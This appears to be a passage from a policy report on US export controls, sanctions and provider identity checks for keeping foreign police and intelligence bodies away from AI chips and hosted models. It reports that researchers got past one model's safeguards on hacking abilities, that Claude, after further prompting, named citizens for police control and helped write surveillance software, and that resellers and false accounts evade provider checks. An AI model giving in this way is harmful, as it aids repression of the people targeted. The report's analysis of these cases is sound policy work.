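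The rule leaves the old opinion largely in place and applies the licence requirement to the chips. If a company in Osaka wants to buy 2,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, and rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese firm, an exporter that knows about the plan needs a licence before it ships. Export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so an exporter cannot protect itself by declining to ask. If the Osaka company finds its Chinese tenant only a year after delivery, the company needs the licence, not the tenant, because BIS treats the new use as an in-country transfer of the chips.

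This way, BIS regulates a service without treating it as an export. It can do so only because the chips have already left the United States, so the EAR covers later changes in how they are used abroad.

#### The threshold

The requirement applies only when a data centre provides such customers with more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, or the same number of H200s, which have more memory but the same TPP.

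760 H100s are very few for training a frontier model but a great many for running a finished one. At 40% of their peak speed, they would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the cut-off in the old control on model weights. But DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that its whole public service, then one of the most popular in the world, ran on an average of about 1,800 comparable Nvidia chips. A police force renting 760 H100s, just under the threshold, would have about two fifths as many.

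BIS adds together the computing power at "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share work and data as a single whole. It counts unconnected sites separately, so a provider could in principle rent 700 chips to a Chinese customer at each of three such sites. It is less clear how BIS will count several customers at one site. In explaining the rule, BIS refers in some places to "companies" and in others to "an entity", so two Chinese tenants with 400 chips each may or may not exceed the threshold together. Morrison Foerster advises data centre operators to consider commenting on the threshold and the counting method.

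#### The headquarters test

The rule applies to customers that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the regulations' name for a group of countries under American arms embargoes. The group has more than twenty members, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). A Chinese firm therefore cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Dubai.

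This test is much simpler than the Entity List's, because nobody has to show that a customer has done anything wrong and BIS does not have to keep up with changes of name. But it ignores conduct, so it covers a Chinese university hospital but not the Saudi interior ministry, because Saudi Arabia is not in the group. BIS will also decide applications case by case, whereas for Hikvision or the Xinjiang police it starts from a presumption of denial.

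#### Services that already exist

A data centre that was already providing this much computing power to such customers has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If it continues without one, it will "face future export restrictions". BIS probably chose this penalty over the more obvious one, a fine, because an unchanged rental involves no new shipment and no change of use, so BIS would struggle to show that the data centre had exported or transferred anything. It can still refuse the operator more chips. Morrison Foerster calls several of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable.

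The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social media company shows its users. Apart from its provisions on renting, the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American parents are exempt if exporters report their shipments.

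### Police bodies, answers and American data centres

A police bureau in Urumqi probably counts as a customer under the new rule. The description of the requirement refers to an "entity headquartered in" the listed countries, and a government office fits that phrase, although the drafters mostly had companies in mind. So the rule extends to Chinese security bodies only because of where they are, as it does to the police in Nicaragua, another listed country.

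Police users like those in Minhang are too small to fall under the rule. Even at a low price of $2 per chip per hour, the Minhang police's whole $200,000 budget for AI agents would rent eleven H100s for a year, and the threshold is 760. An intelligence agency processing a country's phone calls could need far more, but it would have strong reasons to keep its data on its own machines, as the Minhang tender requires.

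It is less clear whether the rule covers answers from a hosted model. The rule applies to "direct or indirect access" to computing power provided "to or for" a customer, and every answer uses some computing power for the customer. On a broad reading, an American developer that ran its model in Osaka and sold large numbers of answers to Chinese companies might need a licence. On a narrower reading, the developer sells text, and the customer has no access to the chips because it cannot choose what runs on them. BIS said it wanted to restrict the running of advanced models as well as their training, which favours the broad reading. The dispute makes no practical difference for a police force, whose questions would have to occupy hundreds of chips around the clock to reach the threshold.

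Data centres in the United States are the largest omission. The licence requirement applies only to exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, and an in-country transfer is one within a foreign country. Nvidia's sale of a chip to a data centre in Virginia is none of these. Stan describes the rule as covering any data centre, anywhere, and BIS uses the phrase "wherever located", but BIS's own summary refers to "overseas data centers".

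The following cases assume that no other rule applies and that the chips were in place before the customer arrived:

| Customer and use | Licence under the November 2026 rule? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s in Osaka | Yes | Above the threshold, and the chips are abroad |
| Same company rents 1,000 H100s in Virginia | No | The chips never left the United States |
| Urumqi police rent 50 H100s in Osaka | Probably not | Below the threshold, unless other Chinese customers' use counts too |
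| Saudi police rent 1,000 H100s in Osaka | No | Saudi Arabia is outside the group |
| Urumqi police question a model hosted in Virginia | No | Nothing leaves the country except the answers |

There is an argument for the second row, though it may look perverse. American courts have jurisdiction over a data centre in Virginia, and the government can order its owner to cut off a customer or hand over records. An operator in Osaka can ignore such an order, so a licence condition on its chips is the best available substitute. The argument would be stronger if a law already required the American operator to refuse the police.

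BIS also did not write the rule with repression in mind. The threats it lists are weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, "algorithmic theft" and disinformation, whereas BIS's 2022 chip rule did mention China's use of AI for surveillance. The new rule is meant to slow the training of advanced models by companies in rival states. A threshold of 760 chips is strict for that purpose, but it would be far too high for a rule meant to keep AI from the police.

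### Listing the supplier of computing power

In the same month, BIS put companies in the Megaspeed group on the Entity List. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought Nvidia chips and supplied computing power from them. CyberScoop reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia made $12 billion in deals and that some of the chips may have ended up in China. Stan reports that American officials suspect Megaspeed of passing chips on.

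Listing Megaspeed differs from listing Hikvision because Megaspeed matters for the chips it rents to others. New chips, spare parts and unpublished software updates now need a licence before they can go to a listed Megaspeed company. The chips it already has keep working, and customers can rent them without breaking Entity List rules, just as an American shop could keep buying Hikvision cameras. The effect should grow as the equipment ages and Megaspeed cannot easily replace it. Customers who need the newest chips will be affected first.

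BIS does not have to identify every end user, such as a police bureau that rents from a data centre, if a listing of this kind can stop the data centre from growing. The method suits a middleman that depends on American hardware. The new rule gives BIS another reason to use it, since Commerce has said that people involved in evasion may face listing.

An Entity Listing would work much less well against a middleman that resells hosted AI models. A company in Singapore, for example, might buy API access from an American developer and resell it to police forces under its own name. If BIS listed the company, the developer could no longer send it chips, weights or unpublished programs. But the developer could lawfully keep answering its requests, because a service does not become an export when the customer is listed. The law would not require the developer to close the account, though a cautious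 developer would probably take the listing as a warning and do so. American suppliers did drop many Chinese customers that the law still allowed them to serve.

### The Remote Access Security Act

On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill meant to close this gap. It would amend the 2018 act on which the export regulations rest to let the Commerce Department control remote access to items as well as their export, re-export and transfer. The bill then went to the Senate, where the Banking Committee handles export controls. For it to become law, the Senate must pass it and the president must sign it.

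The bill essentially treats remote access as a foreign person's use, through the internet or a cloud service, of an item that is under American export jurisdiction and physically somewhere else. This covers chips in Virginia as well as chips in Osaka. Unlike the November rule, the bill would therefore not require a shipment or a change of use abroad.

Whether the new power would reach hosted models depends on what counts as the item. A Chinese customer who rents a server clearly has access to its chips. A customer who sends questions to a model uses the chips only indirectly, so the natural argument is that the customer has access to the model. That argument requires the model to be an item under export jurisdiction. If BIS used the power only for products on its control list, closed weights would not be covered, because the removal of 4E091 took them off the list, and a regulator would have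 to rely on the customer's indirect use of the chips. If BIS applied the power to everything subject to the EAR, it would very probably cover closed models.

If the bill passed, BIS would still have to write a rule to use its new power. The most direct rule for security bodies would add remote access to the acts that need a licence under the Entity List. An American developer would then need a licence before answering any request from the Urumqi police. Like the 2019 listing, the rule would depend only on who the customer is, with no threshold and regardless of where the data centre is.

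Opponents can fairly object that a power to control access to software over the internet would be very broad. Much modern software runs on remote servers, so a careless rule could require licences for email accounts and online maps. It could also drive foreign customers to providers outside the United States, as the Entity List drove Chinese firms to suppliers in allied countries. Limiting the rule to customers on the Entity List would address much of this objection. Providers would have to check their customers against the list, as many exporters already do, but this would not help against customers who conceal their identity.

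Without the bill, BIS would have to reinterpret "export" to cover answers from a hosted model, contradicting an opinion that companies have relied on since 2009. A court might accept that, given how much judges deferred to the government over the listing of Changji Esquel. But that case concerned the reason for a listing, and nobody disputed that the listing applied to exports. Controls on the services Americans provide, including those under sanctions law, avoid this problem because they do not depend on an item crossing a border.

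China's draft AI export controls of October 2026 also leave out API access. This makes little difference to China's own police, who can use Chinese models at home, but it matters for police forces elsewhere. If an American provider refused a foreign security agency, the draft controls would not stop a Chinese provider from selling that agency access to a hosted model.

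## Which other legal tools could bar a security service from a hosted model?

A July 2020 Treasury sanctions listing already bars US companies from running a hosted model for the headquarters of the Xinjiang police. The listing covers services as well as goods, so it applies even though the model's weights never leave the United States. Most other Chinese police forces are not under Treasury sanctions, and a wider BIS rule on foreign security bodies, proposed in 2024, has not been finalized.

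### The sanctions on the Xinjiang police

On 9 July 2020, nine months after the Entity List additions, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) added the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau to its SDN List, along with four current or former officials, including Chen Quanguo, then the region's Communist Party secretary. It added the XPCC three weeks later. Both actions relied on a 2017 executive order that implements the Global Magnitsky Act and lets the Treasury freeze the property of foreigners responsible for serious human rights abuse.

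The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Chinese Entity and Officials* (2020) cites the police's use of AI as one reason for the listing. It describes the Integrated Joint Operations Platform as an AI-assisted system that has created biometric records for millions of Uyghurs.

Sanctions would probably affect a Chinese police bureau more through their ban on services than by freezing its money, since it is unlikely to keep much in American banks. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Global Magnitsky Sanctions Regulations* (2024) prohibit providing funds, goods or services "by, to, or for the benefit of" a blocked person. The ban covers services performed by anyone in the United States and by Americans anywhere, including US companies and their foreign branches. The regulations give legal, accounting and public relations work as examples and add "other services", which is broad enough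 to include answering requests through an API.

An American developer would have to refuse the bureau an account. Selling through an Irish subsidiary would not help if the model ran in Virginia, because the service would still take place in the United States. Selling through a reseller in Singapore would not help either, because the answers passed to the bureau would be for its benefit. The Entity List can't stop such resale. A French company running its own model on its own computers, with no Americans involved, would be outside the ban. But the Treasury may sanction any foreign company that supplies goods or services to a blocked body, and few companies that need dollars would take the risk.

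A provider can also face civil penalties under sanctions law without knowing who its customer was. OpenAI never established which body, if any, the user who asked ChatGPT to help write the "Uyghur-Related Inflow" proposal was working for. If it was the Xinjiang bureau, OpenAI unknowingly provided a forbidden service. In such cases OFAC generally treats good faith and a serious compliance programme as reasons for a smaller penalty or none.

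It is less clear whether Treasury sanctions cover the county police. The 2019 Entity List rule named eighteen local bureaus individually, whereas the Treasury named only the regional headquarters. A company is automatically blocked if blocked persons own at least half of it, but a police headquarters does not own a county bureau as a shareholder owns a company. The regulations also provide that a government agency is not blocked solely because a blocked person controls it. One could still argue that the Kashgar police are part of the regional bureau, or that work for them benefits the bureau because they feed data into the same platform. A cautious provider would refuse to serve them, though the Treasury could settle the question by adding them to its sanctions list.

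### Are a model's answers "informational materials"?

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis for most American sanctions, contains an exemption that a provider might use as a defence. According to Morgan Lewis' *OFAC Signals Policy Change on Holding Conferences with Sanctioned Speakers* (2024), Congress barred presidents in 1988 from using the act to restrict trade in "informational materials", and in 1994 it extended the protection to newer media. The Magnitsky regulations exempt whatever the act exempts, so if a model's answers are informational materials, the Treasury cannot forbid a developer to send them to the Xinjiang police.

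The argument has some basis, because an answer is text and the exemption applies regardless of format or medium. In *TikTok v. Trump* (2020), a federal court in Washington relied on these limits when it stopped the government from cutting off American business dealings with the video app. Doing so would have indirectly restricted what users shared, including much material that did not exist yet.

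However, OFAC's rules for other sanctions programmes, including the one on Iran, have long confined the exemption to works that already exist in full at the time of the transaction. Under that reading, an American publisher may sell a sanctioned ministry a book on policing, but an American consultant may not write the ministry a memo. A model's answer is made to order, like the memo. OFAC (2024) also repeats the exemption in the same guidance where it explains a ban on cloud software for Russian companies, so it evidently does not think that delivering results over the internet turns a service into information.

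The government probably has the better argument for the work that Chinese security users have asked for, such as polishing reports and drafting plans. Its argument is weaker for a model that mainly retrieves published articles, and weakest for open weights, which already exist in full when a police officer downloads them. Switching to export controls would not clearly avoid the defence. The 2018 export control act generally bars BIS from restricting exports, re-exports or transfers of any item that the exemption protects. That clause refers to items, so a BIS ban on Americans' services might escape it. A provider could still argue that the same protection should apply, and could also invoke the First Amendment.

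### The ban on IT services to Russia

Sanctions can also bar the supply of a type of service to a whole country. After Russia invaded Ukraine, an executive order of April 2022 let the Treasury choose categories of services that Americans may not supply to anyone in Russia. On 12 June 2024 the Treasury chose IT services, and the ban took effect on 12 September. It said it wanted to disrupt the Russian defence industry's reliance on Western IT systems.

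OFAC's *Publication of Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations Determination* (2024) bans IT consultancy and design services for any purpose. It also bans technical support and cloud services, but only for business management software, such as accounting and supply-chain systems, and for design and manufacturing software. An American company may not sell a Russian factory a subscription to a cloud-based supply-chain system, even though the factory receives no copy of the software, but it may sell the factory a cloud-based health records system. Free web applications for email and spreadsheets remain available, as do internet access and virtual private networks. Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S., UK and EU Sanctions Alignment* (2024) notes that such limits reduce the ban's effect.

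A chatbot is on neither software list, so a Russian company could probably keep using one to write letters. An AI agent that writes software may be treated differently, because OFAC defines IT design to include writing the code for a custom application or database. The drafters presumably had human programmers in mind, but a Russian company that pays an American developer for an agent to build its internal database gets much the same service as it would from them. The developer would reply that the agent is an off-the-shelf product, which the category excludes.

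The most useful part of the Russia services ban for hosted models is an exclusion that lets Americans provide a service if Commerce allows the underlying software to go to Russia, or would allow it if the software were subject to the EAR. The Treasury could apply the same test to hosted models by asking whether Commerce would let the developer send the customer a copy. For Hikvision or the Kashgar police, the answer would normally be no, because BIS would start from a presumption of denial, so giving them access to the hosted model would be illegal too. This would link a services ban to the Entity List without stretching the meaning of "export".

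The Russian ban depends on the location of whoever ultimately benefits from the service. OFAC allows services to a Russian company's foreign subsidiary if the subsidiary uses them itself, but not if the benefit ultimately goes to someone in Russia. A president would need to issue a new order to impose a similar ban on services to Chinese security bodies, because the 2022 order covers only Russia. The informational-materials defence would still be available, since the new order would rest on the same act. The European Union went further than the United States in October 2025, when it added AI services to those that its companies may not supply to the Russian government or to companies in Russia.

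### Controls on what Americans do

BIS can also regulate the conduct of Americans, even when no American item is involved. This power dates from 1994, when President Clinton directed the Commerce Department to stop Americans from contributing to foreign weapons of mass destruction. Congress extended it in 2018 to cover help for foreign military intelligence services, and BIS issued rules in January 2021. These rules count performing a service as "support" if the person knows that it may help such an agency. An American developer would therefore already need a licence to knowingly answer requests from Chinese military intelligence.

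The 2018 wording left out the police and China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, because neither is a military body. Internazionale's *US lawmakers urge Trump to ban Americans from aiding Chinese security agencies* (2026) recounts how Reuters drew attention to the gap in 2019, when it revealed that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had hired more than a dozen former American intelligence operatives to hack dissidents, journalists and Americans. In December 2022, in the defence act for fiscal 2023, Congress widened the power to cover foreign "military, security, or intelligence services". This gives BIS clear authority to forbid Americans to run a model for a foreign police force, though it has not yet used the power for that purpose.

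### The 2024 proposal on foreign-security end users

In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule under the new power. The draft defines a "foreign-security end user" as a government or other body with authority to "arrest, detain, monitor, search, or use force" in its official duties, from a ministry down to a town police station. It also includes others who do such work, including private prisons, forensic laboratories, labour camps and data centres that analyse genetic information. A company that only makes cameras would not meet the definition, but one that monitored the footage for the police probably would.

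The proposal treats goods and services differently. Exporters would need a licence to send any item on the Commerce Control List to such a body in a country under an American arms embargo or comparable restrictions, including China, Russia and Iran, whether or not the body is named on any list. The requirement would not cover EAR99 goods. It probably would not cover closed model weights either, now that BIS has removed 4E091, in which case this rule alone would not stop a developer from sending a private copy of its model to the Shanghai police.

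Americans would need a licence to support a foreign body only if BIS had put that body on the Entity List with a new footnote 8. A hosted model would count as support, so a footnote 8 entry for a police force would restrict its access to one, which the 2019 entries cannot do. But BIS would have to find and name each force. China has thousands of police bureaus, and BIS took more than three years to name five Hikvision subsidiaries. The draft applies footnote 8 "wherever located", so BIS could also use it against a contractor in Dubai or the police of a country outside the embargoed group.

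BIS would review applications case by case and presume denial where it saw an unacceptable risk of human rights abuse. Civilian ambulance, fire and search-and-rescue services fall outside the definition. If a department combines these services with the police, BIS would consider its applications individually to avoid blocking life-saving equipment, and it promised similar care for safety equipment at airports and stations. An AI model is harder to limit to emergency work than a fire engine, because a department that gets access for its emergency call centre can use the same account to write surveillance reports.

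The same draft would add facial-recognition systems designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning to the control list. It would exempt phone unlocking, building entry and software that detects faces or objects without identifying anyone. These controls would not cover a general language model, though they might cover a product that combined one with face matching.

BIS expected fewer than 200 extra licence applications. Its figures of 29.4 minutes per submission and 33,133 hours in total imply about 67,600 submissions under the existing system, so the new rule would have added about 0.3%. The estimate suggests that the paperwork would be light, but it is a poor guide to the effect on sales, because suppliers that expect a refusal usually don't apply.

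### Objections, and what became of the proposal

BIS had asked for views in 2020, and eleven of the 22 responses favoured controls on end users and end uses over controls on products. Exporters argued that technical definitions quickly go out of date and that equipment useful for repression often has ordinary uses too. Carmakers, for example, were developing face recognition for keyless entry. The 2024 draft, which drew 17 public comments, relies on end-user and end-use controls for most goods but makes an exception for crowd-scanning systems.

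Six senators and representatives from both parties argue that the proposal is too weak. In a letter published by Senator Ron Wyden's office (2026), they ask Commerce to replace the list of embargoed countries with a list of trusted ones, and to require a licence for business with security and intelligence agencies everywhere else. They want security agencies to face the same strict standards as intelligence agencies. A foreign surveillance company would have to swear that it had no such customers outside the trusted countries before American suppliers could treat it as an ordinary customer. The lawmakers would also extend the biometric controls to recognition by gait or heartbeat and to software that sorts people by race or sex.

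For hosted models, their demand for equal standards matters most, because it could end the wait for BIS to name each police force. The sworn statement is less convincing. A company that hides its police customers may also lie about them under oath, especially in a country where American prosecutors cannot reach it. Still, a false statement would show that the company had deceived its supplier, which would make it easier for BIS to list the company.

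The foreign-security proposal appears to have been withdrawn, at least in its original form. In September 2025, a Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summary of the department's regulatory agenda listed as withdrawn a proposal to add and remove items controlled "for crime control reasons". The firm's *In-Transit Shipments, Import Restrictions, Export Controls Among New Rules on DOC Docket* had used almost the same words for a rule due in July 2024, the month BIS published the draft foreign-security rule, so the two are probably the same.

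A companion draft rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), would restrict Americans' support for foreign armed forces and intelligence agencies. It would cover the intelligence agencies of more than 40 countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions to Be Tightened to Aid Human Rights Efforts*, and so could bar an American provider from serving the Ministry of State Security. The firm's summary of the July 2026 agenda, *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, lists the draft among the rules expected within a year but has no entry for a rule on police.

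The six lawmakers wrote on 25 August 2026, when neither rule was final. Nextgov's *Lawmakers press Commerce to restrict Americans from aiding foreign spy agencies* (2026) says this left a gap that lets civilian intelligence services obtain American cyber, surveillance and AI help. The lawmakers state that American companies can still legally provide support services to military, security and intelligence users in China. This is true of most Chinese police forces, but it is too broad given the sanctions on the Xinjiang bureau and the 2021 rule on military intelligence.

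### Commerce's letter to Anthropic

In June 2026 Commerce tried a much quicker method. BIS can require a licence for certain exports by writing to a single company, without issuing a public rule. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed such a letter to Anthropic. It required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could access the company's Mythos and Fable models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), officials acted after another company warned that researchers had found a way past the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities.

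Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Commerce exempted certain trusted partners using Mythos 5 on 26 June, then lifted the restrictions on both models at the end of the month (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

The letter treated use of a hosted model as an export, contrary to three BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Mayer Brown calls this novel and notes that Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS this power. One of the letter's two legal grounds was the rule on military intelligence, which is tied to particular countries, yet the licence requirement applied worldwide. A legal software company with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. In November, BIS returned to a firmer legal basis by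 tying its remote-access rule to chips located abroad.

A narrower letter could order a developer to stop serving a named police force. The rule on military intelligence would not support that order, because the police are not military intelligence. The other ground, a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, is not limited to military intelligence, but the government would still have to persuade a court that answering a question is an export. Anthropic's response suggests that the government may not need to. A developer that depends on officials' goodwill may comply long before a judge rules, and it would lose far less by refusing one police force than by switching off its best models.

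### The European control on cyber-surveillance

The European Union's 2021 regulation on dual-use exports covers "cyber-surveillance items", meaning products specially designed for covert surveillance of people by collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. Even if such a product is not on a control list, an exporter needs authorisation if the national authority has told it that the product may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the exporter learns of such an intended use through its own checks, it must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require authorisation.

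There is no list of countries or customers, so a sale to the police of a friendly government faces the same test as a sale to China, and an authority can act on one transaction without condemning the whole police force. The weakness is that the product definition covers only items specially designed for covert surveillance. A general language model falls outside it, even if a police analyst uses the model to summarise intercepted messages, but a system built on that model to scan private messages and flag dissidents could qualify.

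The regulation also depends on exports, which include making software available electronically to someone outside the Union. It is unclear whether that covers a customer who only uses the software remotely. A separate provision on technical assistance is tied to weapons and military uses, so it would not apply to police. The regulation could therefore stop the sale of a finished surveillance system but still let a police force open an ordinary API account with a European developer.

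### Four customers

The table applies these tools to four customers that want to send questions to a hosted model. The UAE is the example of an American partner. Commerce announced in July 2026 that it was moving the country into a group of mostly close allies. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove's office (2026) and colleagues criticised the decision for lacking evidence that the risk of diversion had fallen. The third column assumes that the United States copied its Russian services ban for China and added AI models to the banned services.

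| Customer | SDN List today | Russia-style ban, applied to China | BIS's 2024 police proposal, if adopted | EU cyber-surveillance control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang Public Security Bureau | Barred | Barred | Adds nothing, because BIS leaves services to the Treasury where sanctions already apply | Only for a purpose-built surveillance tool |
| Zhejiang provincial police, on no list | Allowed | Barred | Allowed until BIS lists it with footnote 8 | Same |
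| Hikvision subsidiary in Dubai | Allowed, as Hikvision itself is not on the list | Allowed unless the benefit goes back to China | Allowed unless it does police work and has a footnote 8 entry | Same |
| UAE interior ministry | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed unless BIS lists it with footnote 8 | Same |

The choice of list matters a great deal for the Hikvision subsidiary. If the Treasury put Hikvision on the SDN List, every company at least half owned by Hikvision would be blocked at once, and American developers could not serve any of them. BIS has a similar rule for the Entity List, but it is suspended until January 2027 and would control only exports even when in force. However, an SDN listing would also freeze Hikvision's American assets and force banks and distributors in many countries to drop it, which is a very large step if the aim is only to close some API accounts.

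The quickest way to bar the Zhejiang police is the existing sanctions power, which the Treasury could use immediately if it had evidence of serious abuse. The UAE ministry is the hardest case. The Treasury can sanction a partner country's police, as it did in 2021 when it listed Bangladesh's Rapid Action Battalion, an elite police unit. Without such a listing, none of the American tools in the table would stop a developer from serving the ministry. Under the trusted-country list that Wyden and his colleagues propose, a developer would need a licence to do so unless Commerce put the UAE on the list.

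## Can a model provider tell who its customers are?

A provider of a hosted model can see what its customers are doing but often cannot tell who they are. OpenAI and Anthropic have both found police and intelligence users on their services, largely through what those users typed. Both companies exclude whole countries and now ask some customers for identity documents. These measures do not stop a police officer who reaches the model through a reseller, or a contractor with a genuine passport from a permitted country. Checks work better when a provider admits only a few approved customers, as both companies do for their strongest hacking tools.

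### What a chip seller and a model host can see

A chip seller learns about its buyer before delivery, because it needs a shipping address and payment. Export rules also require it to check who owns the buyer. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, advises sellers of advanced chips to investigate each customer's corporate structure and headquarters, since a parent company in China is enough to require a licence. After delivery, the seller can't tell whether the chip is rendering films or matching faces, and it can't take the chip back.

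A model provider starts with less information about a customer than an exporter of goods does, but later has far more. A customer can open an ordinary account without a shipping address, using little more than an email address and a means of payment. Every request then passes through computers that the provider or its cloud company controls, so the provider can refuse individual tasks or close the account at once.

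Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, who used Claude to build a national interception system for Mali's state intelligence service. The system covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. The subscriber had the warrant requirement removed from the component that writes an intelligence report on any phone number. Anthropic's records showed one customer with one subscription, and the company could identify the client only from the work itself. Anthropic banned the account, which ended the engineering help, but the system still works because the intelligence service runs it on its own computers with a local language model.

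A provider can also misjudge the requests it sees. The same publication describes a Chinese user who asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it named ten private citizens for the police to control. It also refused when two Iranian units, with 16 accounts between them, asked openly for profiles of people or for propaganda, yet it often helped them write surveillance software. Code that collects names from a website looks much the same whether a marketing firm or a secret police force asked for it.

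Even after an investigation, a provider may be unsure who a customer is. Anthropic had high confidence that the Iranian units belonged to paramilitary and domestic security bodies. It had only medium confidence that a contractor working for government clients ran a Chinese operation cataloguing dissidents, and low confidence that a contractor for Chinese state security was behind an attempt to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria. A provider can still close accounts on such evidence, because its terms of service let it act on what the customer did. A ban on only named police forces would require it to establish who the customer was.

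### Countries, owners and passports

The providers' oldest rule is based on location. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* lists the places where customers may use its API, and omits China, Russia and Iran. OpenAI may block or suspend an account that is used outside the listed places, or one that offers access to people outside them.

The list of supported countries is a poor guide to which governments are repressive. It includes Nicaragua, whose entire national police force is on the Entity List, as well as Myanmar, Eritrea, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Mali. Including these countries is reasonable, since a student in Managua has done nothing to deserve exclusion. But a rule based on country can't admit the student while keeping out the police, and in China it excludes students and police alike.

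In September 2025 Anthropic barred organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of a country where it doesn't offer its products, wherever those organisations operate. The ban, set out in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a country. It would therefore cover a Hikvision subsidiary in Dubai, which American law currently lets a developer serve. In Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), an executive describes the aim as limiting Beijing's use of the technology for military and intelligence purposes. Anthropic expected to lose revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

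Anthropic could adopt this rule without a hearing, a licence system or a vote by government departments, and can drop it just as easily. The rule does little about a security service in a supported country, because no Chinese company owns the service. For such customers, Anthropic relies on its usage policy, which prohibits non-consensual surveillance by anyone.

Providers have also begun to ask for documents. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a business seeking certain models or features may have to give its legal name, address, registration number and intended use. OpenAI may compare these with official records and screen the business for risk. Individuals may have to show a physical government ID and take a selfie, and each person can verify only one account or organisation. A customer who fails keeps its existing access, so the check restricts only the better products.

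Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a similar procedure, run by an outside company, Persona. Anthropic can also demand verification when it detects signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from a country such as China, Russia or Iran, and it can ban an account that fails.

The strictest checks apply to hacking tools. OpenAI says it may verify customers before admitting them to Daybreak, its restricted cybersecurity programme, and limits them to testing systems they own or have permission to test. Since 1 September 2026, users of its most advanced cyber models have also had to log in with a physical security key, according to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*. The key prevents anyone from logging in with only a stolen password and makes approved accounts harder to share.

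Providers still know little about their other customers. When Commerce ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to keep foreigners off two models, the company had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). A passport check would have established this, but most customers had never completed one.

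### Resellers and false accounts

Many users in excluded countries buy access from a reseller, which holds accounts in other people's names and passes requests to the provider. The provider has a record of the account but not of the people using it, so dozens of users may look like one steady user. Anthropic found that one such account, which had been used to draft a grant application for research on viruses related to smallpox, was serving more than a dozen unrelated customers.

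Chinese AI developers have used these channels on an enormous scale to distil Claude's answers into their own models. Distillation is ordinary when a company applies it to its own models, but Anthropic objects to competitors doing it covertly. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company attributed over 16 million exchanges, from about 24,000 false accounts, to three Chinese developers. By September it had attributed many more:

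| Developer | Exchanges disclosed in February 2026 | Exchanges disclosed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
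| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No new count |

A provider can identify a customer and still struggle to shut it out, as Anthropic did with Alibaba. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that in June Anthropic told American officials that operators linked to Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 false accounts between 22 April and 5 June. If that count was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came in the eight weeks after 5 June, at more than three times the earlier daily rate. Otherwise, Anthropic had missed most of the traffic when it made its accusation. When Anthropic banned one large group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

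Anthropic detects distillation campaigns mainly because they are so large. At its peak, Alibaba's traffic averaged about 850 exchanges per account per day, and similar requests arriving from hundreds of accounts at once form a pattern. Traffic spread more thinly is harder to notice. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 accounts, which is fewer than six per account per day and less than many office workers send. A police analyst who uses one account to polish a few reports produces no bulk pattern, so the tools that catch distillation would mostly miss the analyst.

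The same investigation found security users who didn't know they were using an American model. Moonshot and DeepSeek had been sending some customers' requests to Claude and returning the answers as if their own models had written them. Anthropic found engineers among DeepSeek's customers who were building a case management system for a city police force in China, including a tool that compares people's movements with police records by national ID number. One of Moonshot's customers, whom Anthropic judged likely to be connected to the Chinese army, uploaded footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic could not have checked these users' identities, because they had no relationship with it.

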